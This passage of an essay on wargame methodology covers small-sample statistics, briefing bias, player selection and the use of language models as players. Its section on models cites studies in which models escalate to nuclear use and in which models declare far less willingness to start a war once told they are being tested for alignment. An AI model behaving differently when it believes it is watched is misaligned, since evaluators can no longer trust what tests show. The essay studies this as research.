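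Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the value of a wargame lies in how and why players make their decisions as well as in what they decide, particularly if organisers run it only once or twice. They therefore consider the debrief, in which players explain their decisions, essential.

No number of sessions can establish how likely a real government is to take a given path. Researchers can use statistics to generalize from four sessions to others with similar players. Generalizing to governments would also require comparing games with real disputes, and there are almost no real cases involving challenge inspections.

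### How little a few runs can rule out

Let *p* be the true rate of some outcome in sessions of a given kind. The chance that it never occurs in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the sessions leave plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an outcome never occurs in *n* independent runs of an exercise, the upper limit on its rate at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At any higher rate, the chance of never seeing the outcome would be below 5 percent. If the outcome occurs in every run, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of 0.05^(1/*n*).

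| Exercise | Runs | If it never occurs, the rate could be as high as | If it always occurs, the rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 53% | 47% |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 39% | 61% |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 26% | 74% |
| Intelligence Rising, games with a record form | 17 | 16% | 84% |
| Intelligence Rising, all games | 43 | 7% | 93% |

Players wanted a back channel to China in all four runs that Smith and colleagues report, but so few runs are compatible with slightly fewer than half of all similar groups wanting one. The ten runs by Shenk and colleagues had 119 players, but people in the same room influence one another, so the sample size for group decisions is ten. To show with 95 percent confidence that an outcome occurs in fewer than 5 percent of similar groups, an organiser would need 59 runs without it.

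Comparisons between versions are just as demanding. Take the 12 sessions proposed earlier for separating suspicion from fear of falling behind, six with an alarm and six without. Suppose six of the 12 end in sabotage. If the alarm makes no difference, at least four of those six will still be alarm sessions 28 percent of the time, so a split of four to two is very weak evidence that the alarm has an effect. At least five would be alarm sessions only 4 percent of the time.

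All these figures assume that the runs are independent, which is rarely true in a real series. A facilitator who believes that secret programmes usually leak will let them leak in game after game, and players talk to colleagues who play the following month. A rough correction is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per facilitator and *r* is the correlation between outcomes under the same facilitator. If three facilitators had split the 43 games of Intelligence Rising equally, and *r* was 0.1 (an invented value), the 43 games would be equivalent to about 18 independent games, and the upper limit would rise from 7 to about 15 percent.

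If organisers change the rules partway through a series, for example by making cheating harder after game 20, the earlier games measure only how often people cheat under the old rules. Organisers can rotate facilitators, keep the rules fixed for a whole series, and state how many games they ran under each version of the rules.

### Instructions, impatience and the clock

Repeating an exercise does not correct a fault that every run shares. The clearest measurements of such faults come from war games played by language models.

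Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, had models play the leaders of two invented countries that claimed the same province. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders were told to avoid war at all costs, and in 14 of 20 when both were told to pursue their national goal even if it meant war. Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the raw probabilities, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

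A briefing can also steer players less obviously. The prompt for a strategy game in *Age of LLM* (2026) names two ways to win in its opening sentence and lists peace only as a way to force a draw. The game's designers concede that this pointed the models toward victory. Human players may follow a briefing less literally, but the US delegation in Erath's student negotiation also asked for what its instructions told it to want. Organisers should publish every briefing in full and run some sessions without the sentence they suspect of steering players. For example, if State A's briefing says that parliament "will not tolerate cheating", a few teams should play without that line.

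Games also give players a strong bias toward action that does not match reality, as League and Dawson (2026) note in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. People who have given up a day to play may feel they have wasted it if they drop an accusation. An organiser can measure this bias with a blank turn, in which the control team hands out a routine monitoring report that contains no news. If a third of the teams take a harsher step anyway, the same bias probably explains some of the harshness after a real alarm. The listed actions should also include "Wait", and waiting should sometimes lead to a good outcome, for example because State B hands over its logs two days later.

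Short sessions add to the pressure. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an Arctic crisis game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran for NATO defence attachés. Each turn represented about a day, and the attachés had 30 minutes to seek a majority for a joint response. That left no time to sleep on a decision or consult a lawyer. This matters a great deal in a treaty dispute, where State B may have five days to explain itself and State A's ministers may grow calmer or angrier in that time. Organisers could play the dispute by email over two weeks, with one inject a day. If that is impractical, they could give half the teams twice as long and see whether the choices differ.

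### Who plays, who organises and who writes it up

Students often take the place of officials because they are easier to recruit. They may read a treaty as carefully as a diplomat would, but they have no ministry to answer to and have never defended a decision in parliament. Shamir and colleagues avoided the problem by recruiting senior officials to play the cabinets in their European sessions, which few organisers can do often. An easier approach is to run a long series with students and two or three sessions of the same scenario with officials, then report the two groups separately. The students will find most of the unclear rules, and the officials' sessions will give some idea of whether the students' political choices are believable.

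National teams often include nobody from the country they represent. In the Taiwan Strait game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), the institute's own staff played China. An after-action report should label such a team's moves as American expectations of China. If nationals won't come, or can't speak freely, the organiser can ask country specialists who did not play to review the moves afterwards. Four Russia specialists did this for the Arctic game and listed the kinds of Russian behaviour they would have expected but did not see.

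Organisers may also favour a policy, as the AI Futures Project and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do. RAND names the donors behind its work on AGI, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, and states that donors have no influence over its findings. Disclosure helps readers look for bias in a scenario but doesn't remove it. Before play, the organiser should therefore ask a critic of the policy to read the scenario and the planned rulings, and should write down which result would count against the policy. If no result would, the organiser should call the exercise a demonstration.

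Finally, reports tend to obscure disagreement. Wolfe says that the attachés and the Russia specialists agreed on some points and raised widely different concerns on others, but then presents their "combined input". Readers often can't tell whether a criticism came from one of the 19 reviewers or most of them. A better report would give counts, such as "five of eight players would have accused State B", and quote the other three players' reasons.

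### Language models as players

Language models could play through the dispute hundreds of times in an afternoon, but that would solve the problem of small samples only if they played roughly as officials do. The evidence that they do is thin and inconsistent.

The search found only one direct comparison of models with experts in a wargame. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with teams simulated by models in a crisis between the United States and China. According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the simulated teams were significantly more aggressive than the humans, and the way the organisers framed the scenario strongly affected the models' behaviour.

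Wolfe's experts had almost the opposite complaint. ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model when the game took place in November 2025, played Russia against 15 attachés and other officers. It kept up pressure on NATO while staying below open conflict, which the reviewers found realistic. But the Russia specialists thought it too logical and measured, since it never made a direct nuclear threat or approached another leader personally. The organisers' instructions to the model penalised escalation, which may explain its caution. The model also made factual errors. For example, the Latvian attaché noticed that it had based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime convention that provides for no such zone. In a treaty dispute, an invented clause could mislead both teams for an hour.

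In Payne's own simulations, by contrast, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. League and Dawson tried something similar, and their models kept finding peaceful ways out until the researchers gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and also let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they don't claim to know which difference mattered.

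One comparison of language models with students found little agreement after the first round. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the briefings and options that American students had used in four simulations. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of cases in the first round, and in 16 to 33 percent in the second. The second-round figures are about what guessing would produce, since each choice had three to six options and random picks would match 17 to 33 percent of the time. The test may have been unfair to the models, because the students discussed the first-round results before they chose again, while the published prompt asked each model for both rounds at once. The models also heavily emphasized cooperation and stability when explaining their choices, which would make the models poor stand-ins for a minister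 who assumes that State B is lying.

A fixed menu can leave out the answer a respondent would prefer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether a state should cooperate with an arms control agreement, with "yes" and "no" as the only options. For 65 percent of the questions, a model gave the same answer in all five repetitions. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 responses and each time proposed conditional cooperation. A menu that lets State A only accuse State B or drop the matter would also leave out conditional answers. The benchmark has no human answers, so it can't show whether officials would respond as the models did.

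#### What a thousand runs would add

If a model playing State A never left the treaty in 1,000 runs, the formula would put the upper limit on its chance of leaving at 0.3 percent. That limit would apply only to that model with that briefing. League and Dawson compare reading more into it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong answer. Trying different models and prompts helps to reveal such a bias, but measuring its size requires a comparison with something other than models.

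Models also vary less than people. In an auction experiment in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), they set prices within a narrow range and varied less than the human subjects even when given human data to imitate. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that low variety can be acceptable if a researcher cares about the overall pattern and the models reproduce it correctly. But a treaty dispute may depend on one unusually suspicious minister, and a set of near-identical players is unlikely to include one.

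State A also has to guess what State B is hiding. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), pairs of models negotiated fluently but failed to work out each other's hidden positions. A transcript can therefore read like shrewd diplomacy even when neither player has understood the other.

The way an exercise is described can change how a model plays it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 21 to 7, and every model's score fell. The main change in the models' priorities was that the chance of winning counted for less. If organisers tell a model that it is taking part in AI safety research, the model may play State A more gently than it otherwise would.

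Repeated runs are still good for testing the exercise itself. If 200 model games reveal that two rules give different dates for the same deadline, the organiser can fix the conflict before officials play. The organiser can also run models on 20 versions of a briefing to see which sentences change their play, then test the two or three most suspicious ones with people. Panda and Reddie recommend using models to draft injects, prepare answers to players' questions and sort debrief notes. A model could also draft the chip records for an inspection drill, if someone checks them.

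League and Dawson would also study models as decision-makers in their own right, because governments may soon make decisions with AI advisers. In the running case, a model could summarise the inspectors' report for half the State A teams. If those teams accuse State B more often than the others do, the summary may be influencing the verdict.

### A record sheet

Most of these checks depend on knowing what players believed when they acted. Wolfe recommends a "decision audit" for AI players, which would record the alternatives the model considered each turn, why it rejected them and how its choice served its goals. Human teams can keep a similar record. The sheet below is a proposal, filled in with invented answers for a State A team. No published exercise appears to have used it.

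| Inject | Chance of violation, before → after | Action | Reason | What would have changed our mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power alarm | 5% → 40% | Ask State B privately | Too early to accuse anyone | Customer bills that match the chips |
| Engineer's statement | 40% → 60% | Request an inspection | Two separate signs | A screen showing fewer than 27,000 chips |
| State B closes the military hall | 60% → 85% | Ask for the hall's power readings | They are hiding something | Proof that the hall was closed to visitors before the treaty |
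| Inspectors find no sign of a run | 85% → 65% | Request a second visit | Parliament will ask about the hall | A look inside the hall |

The note-taker should keep the players' private estimates as well as the team's figure, to preserve a record of how much they differed. If a team's "before" figure differs from its previous "after" figure, players changed their minds during discussion, without new evidence.

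The control team can then work out how much weight the players gave each inject. It converts each percentage into odds (the chance of a violation divided by the chance of none) and divides the odds after the inject by the odds before it. The players treated the alarm as about 13 times as likely if there was a violation, the engineer's statement as 2.3 times as likely, and the closed hall as 3.8 times as likely. If innocent hosts lock such halls just as often as guilty ones, the players should have finished at about 33 percent instead of 65.

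State B's team should fill in its own sheet, since its government may not know the truth either. It should also estimate the figure State A will write down. If State B guesses 20 percent when State A has written 85, it will probably offer too little and do so too late.

The last column allows a further test. In half the sessions, the control team can supply exactly the evidence State A asked for, if the ground truth permits it. Suppose the inspectors get into the hall and find only the armed forces' declared work. If State A's figure drops to 15 percent but the team still demands another visit, something other than the missing evidence kept the dispute going, and the note-taker should ask the team what it was.
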